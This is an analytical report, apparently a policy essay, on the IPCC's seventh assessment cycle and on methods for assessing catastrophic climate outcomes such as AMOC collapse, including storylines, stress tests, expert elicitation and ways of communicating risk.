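The workshop of 26–28 November 2025 began as a plan for a formal IPCC expert meeting on high-impact events and tipping points. In Hangzhou, Saudi Arabia said such a meeting risked overstating confidence in tipping points. Panama and WGI's other Co-Chair, Robert Vautard, replied that disagreement among experts was the reason to meet. India wanted a workshop instead, with critical voices included. The Co-Chairs offered one, but the Panel still postponed the decision.

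The WCRP then offered to lead the event with the IPCC as co-sponsor, which avoided further delay. The IPCC Secretariat accepted the co-sponsorship request in June 2025, between two sessions of the Panel. New Zealand, France and the WCRP paid for the event. According to the WMO proceedings, Vautard told participants that several countries had proposed a special report on tipping points, and he presented the chapter as a response to the need for a broader subject, since some high-impact events may not involve tipping.

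The WMO proceedings have limited formal standing. They state that co-sponsorship does not imply the IPCC's endorsement and that the IPCC has not reviewed them. The IPCC's website lists them only as supporting material.

The workshop probably has more influence than that suggests. Of the 65 participants, 40 had direct links to AR7, and the organisers drew up the invitation list from sources that included all of Chapter 8's authors. AR7's authors had the recommendations by their first meeting, the following Monday. But the participants leaned towards physical science. Twenty-three were affiliated with WGI, twelve with WGII and five with WGIII, so those who will have to assess hunger, conflict and displacement were a minority.

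### The assessment meant to feed the chapter

The WCRP's review of tipping points is meant partly to inform Chapter 8. Its eight chapters cover definitions, the ocean, ice, northern forests and permafrost, the tropics, modelling, impacts, and conclusions. The review concentrates on the outcomes with the largest physical consequences rather than listing every possible tipping point. Only one chapter is about impacts, so the review will do little to fill the gap in WGII's literature.

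At the workshop, the review's leaders expected to finish around mid-2026, and the WCRP later said it would publish the review that year. It does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. UNFCCC slides from after the workshop still mark the definitions chapter as a draft.

A delay of some months need not keep the review out of AR7, whose authors were still revising their first drafts in November 2026. But other scientists also need time to criticise the review before the IPCC relies on it. Many of the same people are writing the review and AR7, including Gabriele Hegerl, who leads the review and is a lead author in WGI. This overlap makes it easy to pass on the review's findings, but it also makes Chapter 8 a less independent check on them.

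### Where AR7 stood in December 2026

In October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth session in a row to agree when to publish the Working Group reports, and Skea suspended the meeting. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that came out of it.

| Option | WGI | WGII | WGIII |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
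| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The dispute is about whether all three reports should be ready in time for the global stocktake, which ends in late 2028. European governments and small island states want them to be. India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and others say a compressed schedule makes it harder for scientists in developing countries to contribute and for their governments to review drafts.

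The choice of option barely affects when Chapter 8 appears, because WGI's date varies by only a month, but WGII's date varies by nine months. Under option 3, governments would read about the collapse of ice sheets and ocean currents eleven months before they read WGII's account of the harm, and only WGI's report would be ready in time for the stocktake. Under options 1 and 4, the gap is two or three months.

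The Panel resumed online at the start of December. On the 4th, governments agreed on funding that lets work continue into 2027 and again put off deciding the AR7 timeline, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), published three days later, describes the budget as partial and says the IPCC narrowly avoided a financial "precipice".

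A special report on catastrophic change before the next cycle now looks practically impossible. The IPCC (2024) timetable for the cities report allowed about 32 months from the agreed outline, in the summer of 2024, to approval in March 2027. If governments agreed on an outline for a new report at the end of 2027, approval at the same pace would come in August 2030, after the synthesis report due to complete AR7. The 1.5 °C report was quicker, but the Paris conference had asked for it. WGII's authors will also be busy with their main report until at least the middle of 2028.

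The politics have not become easier. The United States, which opposed a second special report in Istanbul, stayed away from Hangzhou, the first session it had missed. Its continued absence would remove one objector but leave China, India and Saudi Arabia. Governments that argued for days over the words "tipping points" in a chapter title would probably argue longer over "catastrophic" in a report title.

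A more realistic route would be to follow the precedent of the cities report, with governments deciding during AR7 on a special report for the eighth cycle. Funders and researchers would then have several years to produce the missing studies. If that cycle starts in about 2030 and moves at AR7's pace, the report would appear in 2033 or 2034.

### Reports by other bodies

Other groups can publish reports without a consensus of 195 governments. The University of Exeter led the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), which came out in October 2025. According to CICERO (2025), a climate research centre in Oslo, 160 scientists from 87 institutions in 23 countries contributed. They concluded that the world is on the brink of several tipping points and that overshooting 1.5 °C raises the risk of crossing more.

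The report goes further than Chapter 8 can, covering both how governments might manage the risks and "positive" tipping points, meaning desirable changes that speed themselves up. Including positive tipping points makes the report more useful to campaigners, but stretches the term in the way that Kopp and colleagues criticise. Because the report is organised around tipping points, it is not the natural place to assess a catastrophe that begins with several bad harvests or a trade collapse.

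An excerpt published by the Global Challenges Foundation (2025) contains the phrase "catastrophic risks to billions of people". To use that phrase in a Summary for Policymakers, IPCC authors would have to state how confident they were and get every delegation to agree to it. The Exeter group needed only the agreement of its own authors and reviewers. But because governments did not approve the text, a negotiator who finds it inconvenient can ignore it more easily than an IPCC summary that their own government accepted line by line.

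## Methods and scenarios a report on catastrophic change would need

If governments commissioned a report on catastrophic climate change for the eighth assessment cycle, its authors would have few studies to assess and hardly any probabilities. But flood planners, disaster researchers and IPCC authors already use most of the methods the report would need. No IPCC report has applied them all to one subject.

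### Setting the scope by severity

IPCC chapters usually start with a physical change and follow it to its effects. A report on catastrophic change would do better to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic, then look for ways it could happen. The WMO proceedings from the 2025 Paris workshop similarly advise researchers to organise assessments by societal impact instead of by temperature scenario.

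A report on catastrophic change would need population projections, death tolls from past disasters and a list of possible dangers. It could set bands of severity, such as 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion deaths within a decade, and list the ways climate change could contribute to each. These bands would avoid the problem with Kemp and colleagues' fixed threshold. The IPCC could then use the list to work out what kinds of expert to recruit.

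*It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* defines a class of food crisis by its rapid onset, multi-year duration and extreme size, whatever the cause. Possible causes include a volcanic or nuclear winter, simultaneous harvest failures, AMOC collapse, and a breakdown in the trade in fertiliser, fuel and machinery. Such a breakdown in trade could cut staple crops by up to 40 per cent. Climate change would cause only some of these crises, but a grain reserve might help with several.

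Counting deaths worldwide has a serious flaw, because a country of 10,000 people could disappear without reaching the lowest band. Michael Taylor, a climate scientist who spoke for small islands at the Paris workshop, said that sea-level rise and stronger hurricanes threaten the islands' existence. The report would need a second scale, for the share of a nation's people who die or have to leave. On either scale, authors can list only the routes to catastrophe that occur to them, which is a reason to include people from outside climate science at this stage.

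### A small set of standard scenarios

Research teams can compare their results only if they start from the same set of scenarios. The set also has to be small, because catastrophes often involve combinations of scenarios. Six scenarios make 15 possible pairs, and twenty make 190.

Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK*, built one of the few sets that planners can use directly. They drew on a "toolkit" that Richard Wood and colleagues had proposed in 2023. It covers four kinds of hazard: unprecedented or compound weather, climate change beyond the IPCC's likely ranges, tipping points, and unexpected human actions, such as a jump in emissions from one industry. For each hazard, scientists would supply:

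- storylines of how it could come about
- storylines of its impacts, with the thresholds beyond which people could no longer adapt
- early-warning indicators
- a monitoring system to track those indicators.

The worst case differs from one user to another, so Arnell's team wrote six long-term scenarios for the toolkit, one of them in two versions. A coastal planner in western Europe has to worry about both West Antarctic ice and the AMOC, while an inland farmer can mostly ignore the ice.

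| Scenario | Assumed cause | Effect in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced warming | Very high emissions, strong carbon-cycle feedbacks or high climate sensitivity | The most extreme of the existing RCP8.5 projections, with the world more than 4 °C warmer by 2100 |
| Rapid cuts in particle pollution | Less cooling from particles in the air | Up to 0.75 °C of extra warming, peaking in 2040 and gone by 2100 |
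| Volcanic eruption | A tropical eruption the size of Tambora in 1815 | Up to 2.5 °C cooler within nine months and up to 20% less rain, fading over five years |
| Stronger Arctic warming | A weaker winter jet stream, further south | By 2100, winters 1.5 °C cooler than otherwise, with 20 percentage points less rain |
| Ocean change: AMOC | A collapse that starts in 2030 | 5–6 °C cooler than otherwise by 2050, with 25–35% less summer rain |
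| Ocean change: subpolar gyre | Collapse of a rotating current system south of Greenland | Up to 2.5 °C cooler, with 10 points more winter rain and 10 points less summer rain |
| Fast ice loss | Greenland and Antarctica lose ice quickly | 2.0–2.2 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 |

Most of Arnell and colleagues' scenarios are adjustments that an engineer can apply to the national projections already in use. The methods vary. The eruption scenario uses the largest eruption in a set of climate simulations, and the sea-level scenario uses the 95th percentile of AR6's low-confidence projections. Arnell and colleagues give no likelihoods and say only that each scenario is physically plausible.

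A second set covers extreme months and seasons, which could happen in any year. Hot months are 4 to 6 °C above the long-term average and cold ones 4 to 7 °C below it. Wet months bring 2.5 to 3 times the usual rain and dry ones a tenth of it. In windy months the average wind is 60 to 80 per cent stronger than usual. In some scenarios such weather persists, including one with three times the normal rainfall over a year. *High-impact low-likelihood climate risks in the UK* (Arnell, 2026) has since turned most of the long-term scenarios into indicators of risk.

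The UK set has limits that matter more for a global report. The team considered an abrupt change in the South Asian monsoon but rejected it because it would have little direct effect on British weather. It could still affect Britain through food prices, but the scenarios leave out indirect effects from abroad. Some scenarios also depend on very little evidence. The subpolar gyre figures, for example, come from one climate model.

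A global report might start with a list like this:

- warming of 4.4 °C by 2100, the 95th percentile under AR7's High scenario
- an AMOC collapse in a world already about 3 °C warmer
- a sea-level rise of 1.6 metres by 2100
- harvest losses above 10 per cent in all the main maize exporters, two years running
- a nuclear war or a Tambora-sized eruption in a world 3 °C warmer, to study Kemp and colleagues' "latent risk".

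The definition of the category determines which scenarios on this list the report would include. The Met Office's *High Impact Climate Possibilities (HICP) glossary of terms, and guidance* (2026) leaves out compound weather, whose effects are often more local, and unexpected human actions, because it focuses on how the climate behaves. These exclusions are reasonable for a weather service, but in a report on catastrophe they would remove the harvest failures and the nuclear war, which are probably among the scenarios with the most deaths.

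### Storylines that all three Working Groups share

A scenario describes the physical change, and a storyline traces its consequences for people and policy. In AR6, WGI wrote storylines of high warming and sea-level rise, but WGII did not write a matching account of the harm. The Paris workshop recommended that all three working groups write storylines together.

WGI would first set the timing, extent and speed of the change. WGII would use those figures to assess the effects on harvests, health and cities. WGIII would check which ways of cutting emissions still work, since drought can disable hydropower and fire can destroy forests planted to store carbon. WGI would then adjust the warming for any extra emissions. The report would have one account and one set of numbers, whereas readers now have to combine three volumes that may rest on different assumptions. Nordic governments have tried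 a smaller version. In October 2025 they sponsored a workshop for climate scientists, social scientists and stakeholders, according to *Nordic report highlights risks linked to AMOC tipping* (2026), from Sweden's weather service, SMHI.

A good storyline can be too convincing, because detail makes it more vivid while each added step makes it less probable. If a storyline has five steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 17 per cent chance of happening. Authors can reduce this problem by rating the evidence for every step and describing what would stop the chain.

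### A storyline of AMOC collapse

The storyline has to define "collapse". The Met Office lists four meanings: a large weakening that might be recoverable, the crossing of a tipping point, the long decline that follows, and a complete stop in the flow. This example starts well into the decline, when the current no longer carries much heat north, in a world about 3 °C warmer than before industrialisation. It does not address whether this will happen.

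The ratings below are judgements for this example, not IPCC findings. "Strong" means several lines of evidence agree, "weak" means studies are few or conflicting, and "absent" means there seems to be no usable published estimate.

| Link | Evidence for the direction | Evidence for the size |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse to regional climate | Strong | Weak |
| Regional climate to crops | Strong | Weak |
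| Crops to trade and prices | Strong | Weak |
| Prices to hunger | Strong | Weak |
| Hunger to conflict or state failure | Weak | Absent |
| Policy to less harm | Weak | Absent |

Climate models agree on the broad pattern of a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). In the simulation behind *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, Arctic sea ice reaches 50° N in March, the latitude of Cornwall, and the tropical rain belt moves south. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites model averages of 29 per cent less annual rain in the West African monsoon and 19 per cent less in the Indian monsoon. A 2025 study described in BBC Science Focus' *The US coastline is heading for an ocean disaster* found that cold extremes could reach −20 °C in London and −48 °C in Oslo even with global warming.

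The sizes of the effects are less certain because they depend on how warm the world is when the current collapses. If warming alone increased Indian monsoon rain by 10 per cent and the collapse then cut it by 19 per cent, the net loss would be about 11 per cent. The speed is uncertain too. Arnell and colleagues assume that a collapse has its full effect after 20 years, whereas the deep circulation in climate models takes 50 to 100 years to shut down.

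*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* cites a study in which an AMOC collapse reduces the arable share of Great Britain's land from 32 to 7 per cent. It attributes this to cooling, but the remedy it discusses is irrigation, so drought must account for a good part of the loss. Global estimates are hard to compare. *Assessing the Risk of Global Catastrophic Food Failure from AMOC Collapse*, a working paper with preliminary crop modelling, projects a fall of about 11 per cent in global yields. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* says that a collapse could eliminate half of the zones where wheat and maize grow. Both could be right, because land that no longer suits wheat may suit another crop, but a government couldn't use either estimate to plan its grain imports.

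The working paper projects that food prices would rise by 30 to 100 per cent. Divided by the loss of yield, that is a rise of between 2.7 and 9 per cent for each 1 per cent of lost harvest. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how governments and traders would react. *Agriculture, bioenergy, and water implications of constrained cereal trade* explains that these reactions are hard to learn from the past because weather, yields and trade decisions all act at once, and researchers observe only the combined result.

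The working paper also estimates that 100 to 500 million more people would be undernourished. That would be a disaster, but even the upper figure is about 6 per cent of humanity, and most undernourished people do not die of it. The storyline would need war, state collapse or a second shock to reach Kemp and colleagues' threshold. Global Tipping Points (2023), an assessment by tipping-point researchers, says that large falls in food production are likely to cause social, economic and political disturbance, but this is not an estimate of deaths, and the evidence does not show that such disturbance would turn a food crisis into a global catastrophe.

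WGIII's part of the storyline begins with carbon. *AMOC collapse could turn Southern Ocean into carbon source* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2026) reports that a shutdown could release enough carbon from the Southern Ocean to add 0.2 °C of warming over hundreds of years. By AR6's best estimate of warming per tonne, that much warming corresponds to about 440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than people would emit between 2024 and 2100 in AR7's Low-to-Negative scenario. *The Forest After Tomorrow* projects that spruce would lose much of its European range and that colder, shorter growing seasons would reduce the carbon Scandinavian forests take up. A country that relied on its forests to reach net zero would have to cut emissions elsewhere.

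Governments could cut emissions to make a collapse of the AMOC less likely, monitor the current, and prepare for a collapse. The Icelandic Meteorological Office's *Nordic report on the impacts of a AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation* (2026) describes recommendations of all three kinds. Preparing is difficult because most adaptation plans assume a warmer climate. If the UK had warmed by 2 °C when the AMOC collapsed, a cooling of 5 to 6 °C would leave it 3 to 4 °C colder than before the warming. On the US coast, a collapse would worsen the sea-level rise already under way. *Adaptation planning in the context of a weakening and possibly collapsing Atlantic* cites an extra 10 to 25 centimetres there by the end of the century.

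Iceland classes AMOC collapse as a national security matter, although its climate council has asked what that means in practice, according to ArcticToday's *Iceland's climate council warns government to act now on Atlantic current collapse*. *AMOC Observation as Critical Infrastructure* reports that Finland's security planning also recognises the danger, and urges Nordic ministers to fill gaps in the instruments that measure the current. But Rost (2026), in *Sweden's Food System Vulnerability to AMOC Collapse*, found no attention to AMOC risks in Swedish agriculture, food security or welfare systems. Nobody seems to have calculated how much harm any of these measures would prevent, so a report could list the options but not rank them.

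### Causal networks

A storyline follows one causal path, while a causal network also shows the other paths and any feedback loops. The Paris workshop recommended that WGII draw such networks. Each would start from a tipping element, trace its effects on the local conditions that affect people, such as extreme heat, and then show the resulting harm in each sector and how it spreads between sectors. Authors would need published studies and experts on each system. They would draw an arrow for each effect and record its direction, size, delay and quality of evidence.

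The four branches that matter most in the AMOC example are hunger, health, finance and conflict. Lost harvests lead to hunger, which weakens resistance to disease, while cold and heat kill people directly. A government that pays more for imported grain may have to borrow more, and if it defaults it can no longer buy the grain. Shortages may also set off unrest that damages the next harvest. The evidence on health is reasonably good for single hazards but much thinner for finance, and AR6 found only a weak link between climate and conflict.

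The loops could also help distinguish a shock that societies absorb from a self-sustaining cascade, a question the workshop left open. Suppose that a lost harvest removes 10 units of food from the market and that each unit lost causes a further 0.3 units of loss through export bans and unrest. The total loss is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 14 units, which societies absorb. If each lost unit causes 0.8 more, the total is 50. At 1 or above, the losses keep growing until something outside the loop stops them, and societies in effect tip.

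Nobody has measured that number for the world food system, and it probably rises as stocks shrink and governments panic. Networks also become too large to be useful, since almost everything affects almost everything else. The World Climate Research Programme's review had to choose what to include for this reason. Its impacts chapter assesses food, buildings and infrastructure, health, migration, and the economy. The first list of systems included "peace instability", but the chapter now treats peace as one of the background conditions that make a society vulnerable. This keeps the chapter manageable, but makes it hard to show a feedback loop from hunger to war and back to hunger.

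### Stress tests

In a stress test, analysts apply a scenario to a system and make the scenario more severe until the system fails. Bank supervisors do this with hypothetical recessions. The test requires a scenario, a model or plan of the system, and an agreed definition of failure. Analysts learn how severe the scenario must be to cause failure and which part of the system fails first. A government can use these results without knowing the scenario's probability.

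If a country eats 100 units of grain a month, imports 60 and keeps 300 in store, the store would last five months (300 ÷ 60) after imports stopped. If the weather that stopped the imports also halved the country's own harvest, the shortfall would be 80 units a month and the store would last less than four months. Doubling the store would double these times, but an AMOC collapse would last for generations, so the useful test for that scenario is whether the store could cover the years that farmers would need to change crops.

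British planners have used extreme scenarios for sea level for over a decade. The official plan for the Thames Estuary uses one as a test, and several agencies require a "credible maximum scenario" for projects whose failure would be disastrous. Arnell and colleagues note that, among the subjects they cover, such scenarios are widely used only for sea level, with further examples in the United States, the Netherlands, France, Belgium and Denmark. This is probably because planners had numbers for sea level but not for the other subjects. In the National Centre for Atmospheric Science's *Climate scientists explain*, Ed Hawkins warns that flood defences and energy grids could fail under conditions more extreme than their designers assumed.

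A stress test can find only the failures its model contains. A trade model that omits export bans would show grain flowing to whoever pays most, which did not happen in 2008. Officials may also take a pass as proof of safety. A global report should therefore run each scenario through several models and publish the failures that appear in some models but not others.

### Structured expert elicitation

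Where no model exists, authors can ask experts for their judgement in a controlled way. The organisers choose experts with different views and define each quantity exactly. In a widely used version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, they give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer. An expert whose ranges contain the right answer for only four of ten questions is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts. The organisers give such experts less weight when they combine the estimates.

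In the ice-sheet elicitation behind AR6's low-confidence sea-level range, the organisers tested experts with questions whose answers were already known. According to the WMO proceedings, those writing the WCRP's review have considered using elicitation for thresholds and risks, to avoid overconfidence. But it is hard to test experts on catastrophes. An expert who predicts next year's wheat price well may know little about how governments would behave in a world 4 °C warmer, and the organisers have no known answers from such a world to use in a test.

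It helps to ask experts about one link in a causal chain at a time. Few people can say anything sensible about the chance that climate change will kill 2 billion people. But a panel of grain traders, former trade ministers and historians of famine could say something about the chance that at least two large grain exporters would ban exports if all the large exporters lost a third of their harvest in the same year. The organisers should publish the individual answers as well as the average. If half the panel says 1 per cent and the other half says 40, an average of about 20 per cent hides the disagreement.

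### Bounds on a probability

When experts can't agree on one figure, authors can still give a lowest and a highest defensible value for each link in a causal chain, then multiply the lowest values together and the highest values together. As an invented example, suppose the AMOC has a 1 to 20 per cent chance of starting an irreversible collapse this century. A collapse has a 30 to 90 per cent chance of causing a world food crisis, and the crisis has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of killing more than 100 million people. The chance that all three happen is between 0.03 and 9 per cent.

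The top of that range is 300 times the bottom, but the range can still settle some decisions. A grain reserve that is worth building at a probability of 0.02 per cent is worth building at every value in the range. The strong climate policy in the earlier example remains undecided, because the 2.5 per cent it needed falls within the range. Research would help most on the first link, which accounts for a factor of 20 in the range, compared with 3 for the second and 5 for the third.

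Other routes to the same death toll can only raise its total probability. If the chance of reaching it through simultaneous harvest failures without an AMOC collapse were 0.1 to 3 per cent, the chance of reaching it by either route would be between 0.1 and 12 per cent. A policy that is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 10 per cent would not be justified by the AMOC route alone, but it might be justified by both routes together. A government that judged each route separately could therefore reject it by mistake.

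Bounds do not protect against an error that all the experts share. For example, if they have all overlooked a way for the food system to fail, the true probability could lie above the upper bound. Authors should therefore describe the bounds as the limits of current judgement and keep AR6's practice of naming the processes that each range includes.

### The shortage of evidence

All of these methods need published research, and there is little of it. *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points* notes that few detailed studies examine how an AMOC shutdown would affect particular sectors, although the AMOC is among the best-known tipping elements. A participant in Paris complained that research on tipping points often stops at the physical impacts, without assessing economic damage or conflict. The literature on ecosystems covers the Amazon much more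 than Asia or Africa, and several speakers stressed how little research capacity poorer countries have.

The most direct remedy is for research funders to commission studies before the report begins. The British government's climate resilience programme commissioned the UK scenarios, which appeared about two and a half years after Wood's team published the toolkit. Papers on the resulting risks are still under review. At that pace, studies commissioned in 2027 would be ready for a report in the early 2030s. But the same small group might propose the scenarios, carry out the studies and then assess them. Funders could reduce that risk by paying at least two independent teams for each scenario, including teams in the countries that would suffer most.

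Historical and security research could fill other gaps. The Tambora eruption of 1815 led to a cold summer, failed harvests, expensive grain and riots in Europe, so historians can document several steps between a climate shock and its social effects that climate models can't simulate. They can't show how a modern grain market would have responded, and accounts of societies that collapsed are easier to find than accounts of those that coped. IPCC rules already let authors use government and institute reports if they check the quality and reviewers can see the reports. Authors could therefore use the public parts of national risk assessments, but not classified work. This restriction should stay, even though some of the most relevant studies of food and conflict may be secret, because an IPCC finding that outside scientists couldn't check would not be worth having.

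The most ambitious idea is a joint body with other assessors. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for nature roughly what the IPCC does for climate. The Paris participants wanted to borrow its methods for assessing losses that have no market price, such as the loss of culture and social cohesion. The World Health Organization could contribute on famine and disease. But two sets of governments would have to approve the text, and the IPCC's own members have failed six times to agree on a timetable. IPBES will also be busy with its second global assessment until about late 2028. The IPCC and IPBES held a joint workshop in 2020, and another would bring in most of the expertise without a joint approval session.

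Commissioning studies looks like the best use of money, because the other two remedies can add perspective but can't provide the missing estimates of what happens after a large food shock.

### What fits into AR7

AR7's outlines are final and WGI's authors are already revising their drafts, so only additions that fit existing chapters are realistic. The best candidate is one shared AMOC storyline, in which WGI would cover the climate, WGII food and health, and WGIII forests and carbon. Governments removed storylines from WGI's outline, but authors can still write them. Under a timetable that puts WGII's report eleven months after WGI's, the physical part of the storyline would have to be final long before the account of the harm, so the groups would need to agree on its figures during 2027.

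Authors could also draw a causal network for simultaneous harvest failures, with an evidence rating on each arrow. As the Paris workshop suggested, they could add maps of the climate after an AMOC collapse to the IPCC's Interactive Atlas, the public website that displays its projections. Where experts have published probabilities, authors could report the lowest and highest. None of this requires new research or a government decision, although governments would still argue over anything that went into a Summary for Policymakers.

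The IPCC would need a separate report to cover outcomes selected for their severity, or combinations of climate change with war or pandemics, because AR7's chapters are organized by physical system, sector and region. Research teams would first have to run global stress tests and expert elicitations on trade, finance and conflict, which a special report could then assess. The IPCC could prepare by holding an expert meeting before the eighth cycle, where climate scientists and specialists in food, finance and security would agree on standard scenarios. Research teams could start using those scenarios immediately, even if governments never commissioned the report.

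## Telling policymakers about outcomes without known probabilities

Policymakers considering an extreme outcome will want to know how bad it would be, how likely it is, when it could happen and what they can do about it. Scientists can often describe the harm, the earliest plausible date and the options even when they can't give a probability. In *Climate science needs to take risk assessment much more seriously* (2019), Rowan Sutton, a climate scientist who now directs the Met Office Hadley Centre, argues that WGI has concentrated on likelihood and neglected the rest. His example is AR5's SPM, which listed an AMOC collapse this century as very unlikely without describing its effects.

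### What AR6's summary answers

The WGI summary for AR6 does better. The table shows its answers for two extreme outcomes.

| Question | AMOC collapse | Rapid loss of Antarctic ice |
|---|---|---|
| How bad? | The tropical rain belt moves south, the African and Asian monsoons weaken and Europe dries, with no amounts given | Sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 |
| How likely? | Medium confidence that there will be no abrupt collapse before 2100 | "Cannot be ruled out" |
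| By when? | Nothing on collapse after 2100 | Two dates, under the highest emissions scenario |
| What to do? | Only that such outcomes become more probable as the world warms | The same |

The last row has little in it partly because WGII covers adaptation, and governments approved its summary six months later. According to the WMO proceedings, a group discussing adaptation and mitigation at the Paris workshop wanted summaries to emphasise impacts more than physical phenomena, and to state clearly what scientists know even when the timing is uncertain.

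IPCC reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, but their summaries could give policymakers more useful information without doing so. De Meyer, Steller and colleagues (2024) report in *AR7 Idea Generation Workshop* on a 2023 London meeting of about 170 policymakers, practitioners and IPCC authors. They distinguish "actionable" information, which helps people understand how to act, from prescriptive advice, which tells them what they should do. For example, it would be actionable to state that a sea wall built for 1 metre of sea level rise could fail by about 2080 if Antarctica loses ice quickly, but prescriptive to tell a city to replace the wall.

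### High-impact outcomes beside the likely range

As work on AR6 began, Sutton (2018), in *ESD Ideas*, proposed that WGI choose a few important quantities and report a "physically plausible high-impact scenario" for each, next to the likely range. The paper defines this as a storyline that fits all the evidence and would do substantially more harm than anything in the likely range. IPCC authors would state how likely the scenario is and what would follow if it happened, with a separate confidence level for each statement.

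Sutton rewrote three findings from AR5 to show the difference. For climate sensitivity, AR5 had judged a value above 6 °C very unlikely. Sutton kept that judgement and added that such a value would very likely bring warming well above 2 °C by 2100 under every scenario except the lowest. All the information he used was already somewhere in AR5.

Sutton argues that risk depends on likelihood multiplied by impact, and that impact rises steeply at the high end. On the lognormal curve fitted earlier to AR6's range, climate sensitivity has about a 41 per cent chance of being within half a degree of 3 °C and about a 7 per cent chance of being within half a degree of 5 °C. Values around 5 °C would therefore add as much to the expected harm as values around 3 °C if they did about six times the damage. Whether they would is uncertain, but the factor is small enough that nobody should leave them out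 by default.

Sutton's 2018 proposal works better for climate sensitivity than for ice sheets. He wanted authors to choose scenarios they judged "very unlikely" (a probability of up to 10 per cent), but the IPCC could not assign even that range to rapid Antarctic ice loss in AR6. His 2019 paper is more flexible, recommending a small set of scenarios that together span the uncertainty but have no individual probabilities.

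He expected the objection that impacts are WGII's job, and replied that only WGI can say how far the AMOC would shift rainfall or raise sea level. He also expected objections that WGI would be accused of scaremongering. He thought this fear was one reason for the focus on likely ranges, and that it was misguided because governments need to know about such scenarios.

### The probability of crossing a harmful threshold

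Most graphs of future climate show how much change to expect by each date. Sharpe (2019), in *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know*, proposes choosing a harmful threshold first and then showing how the probability of crossing it grows over time. A frog in a pan might ignore the news that the water will be 2 °C warmer in five minutes. It would probably jump if it heard that its chance of boiling to death was 1 per cent within five minutes and 100 per cent within twenty.

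Sharpe, a policy researcher then at University College London, starts from the three variables in any changing risk: probability, impact and time. A graph can fully explore only two of them at once, with the third held fixed. Any fixed date or probability is arbitrary, and a larger danger may lie just beyond a date such as 2100. But some levels of impact are real thresholds, such as the collapse of a building or the failure of an insurance company, and regulators in those fields already limit the probability of reaching them.

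By Sharpe's rough count, WGII's AR5 volume had 26 figures that graphed impact over time and only four that graphed probability over time. Two of those four used a threshold defined by physical harm, and both concerned corals.

London can serve as a worked example. Stott, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *We need a global assessment of avoidable climate change risks*, take 3 metres as the largest increase in peak water level that the present Thames Barrier system could be adapted to handle. They assume that half a metre of this comes from higher storm surges and 2.5 metres from sea-level rise. The table gives the chance that the sea will have risen by more than 2.5 metres. These illustrative percentages come from lognormal curves fitted to the AR6 projections given earlier, and they use the global rise as a stand-in for London's, as Stott and colleagues do.

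| Year | Low emissions (SSP1-2.6), range across the three methods | Very high emissions (SSP5-8.5), models without ice cliffs | Very high emissions, expert elicitation | Very high emissions, ice-cliff model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | below 1% | below 1% | 3% | below 1% |
| 2150 | about 1% or less | 4% | 26% | 85% |
| 2300 | 2–28% | 76% | 81% | above 99% |

Under very high emissions, all three methods give a better than even chance of the crossing by 2300, though a reader who looked only as far as 2100 would conclude that London had little to worry about. The disputed collapse of ice cliffs mainly affects when the crossing happens. Cutting emissions makes a large difference under every method, but the usual graphs hide this from policymakers asking what they can do.

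The IPCC has low confidence in every projection for 2300. The designers of AR7's scenarios consider SSP5-8.5 implausible, so a real version of this table would need results for their High scenario. Averaging the three columns for very high emissions would hide the most useful information about 2150, which is the spread from 4 to 85 per cent.

For other dangers, the evidence is weaker than a smooth curve suggests. Stott and colleagues also plot the chance that Belém, in Brazil, will have more than seven days a year of humid heat beyond what the human body can tolerate. The chance stays near zero under low emissions and rises sharply from mid-century under high emissions. But they built the curve by assuming a normal distribution around the results of three climate models, with low, medium and high sensitivity. They call the probabilities illustrative and acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate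 them robustly.

When scientists can't justify a probability, Sharpe suggests using words, such as the five levels from "low" to "critical" that the British government uses for the threat of terrorism. He found that the science was less of an obstacle than deciding what society most wants to avoid, which officials may not know until they have seen the range of possibilities. Sharpe and Sutton both co-authored the 2026 article, which recommends that scientists and decision-makers set the thresholds together.

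### Diagrams with and without tipping

The Paris participants proposed two sets of burning embers, one with tipping events and one without. Authors would not need any probabilities to draw them. The participants also wanted the diagrams to show how well adaptation would still work after tipping, since an event could turn a limit that money can overcome into one that it can't.

The format suits some systems better than others. An ember's colour deepens as the world warms, which fits Amazon dieback because dieback would add to a harm that is already growing. An AMOC collapse would make northern Europe colder, so a farmer there could face a different danger rather than more of the same one. Two maps would show that change more clearly than two bars.

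### Planning without a probability

Engineers have two main ways to act on an outcome whose probability nobody knows. They can stress-test a long-lived asset against a high-end scenario, as British planners do for sea level, or they can apply minimax, which here would mean paying for full protection now. Stress-testing is cheaper because the planner only has to make sure that the defences can be raised later.

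The other is the adaptation pathway, a sequence of measures with a rule for moving from one to the next. Kopp and colleagues describe pathways that start with low-regret options and switch to others as conditions approach a threshold. National or local planners have used adaptation pathways in the Netherlands and New Zealand, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*.

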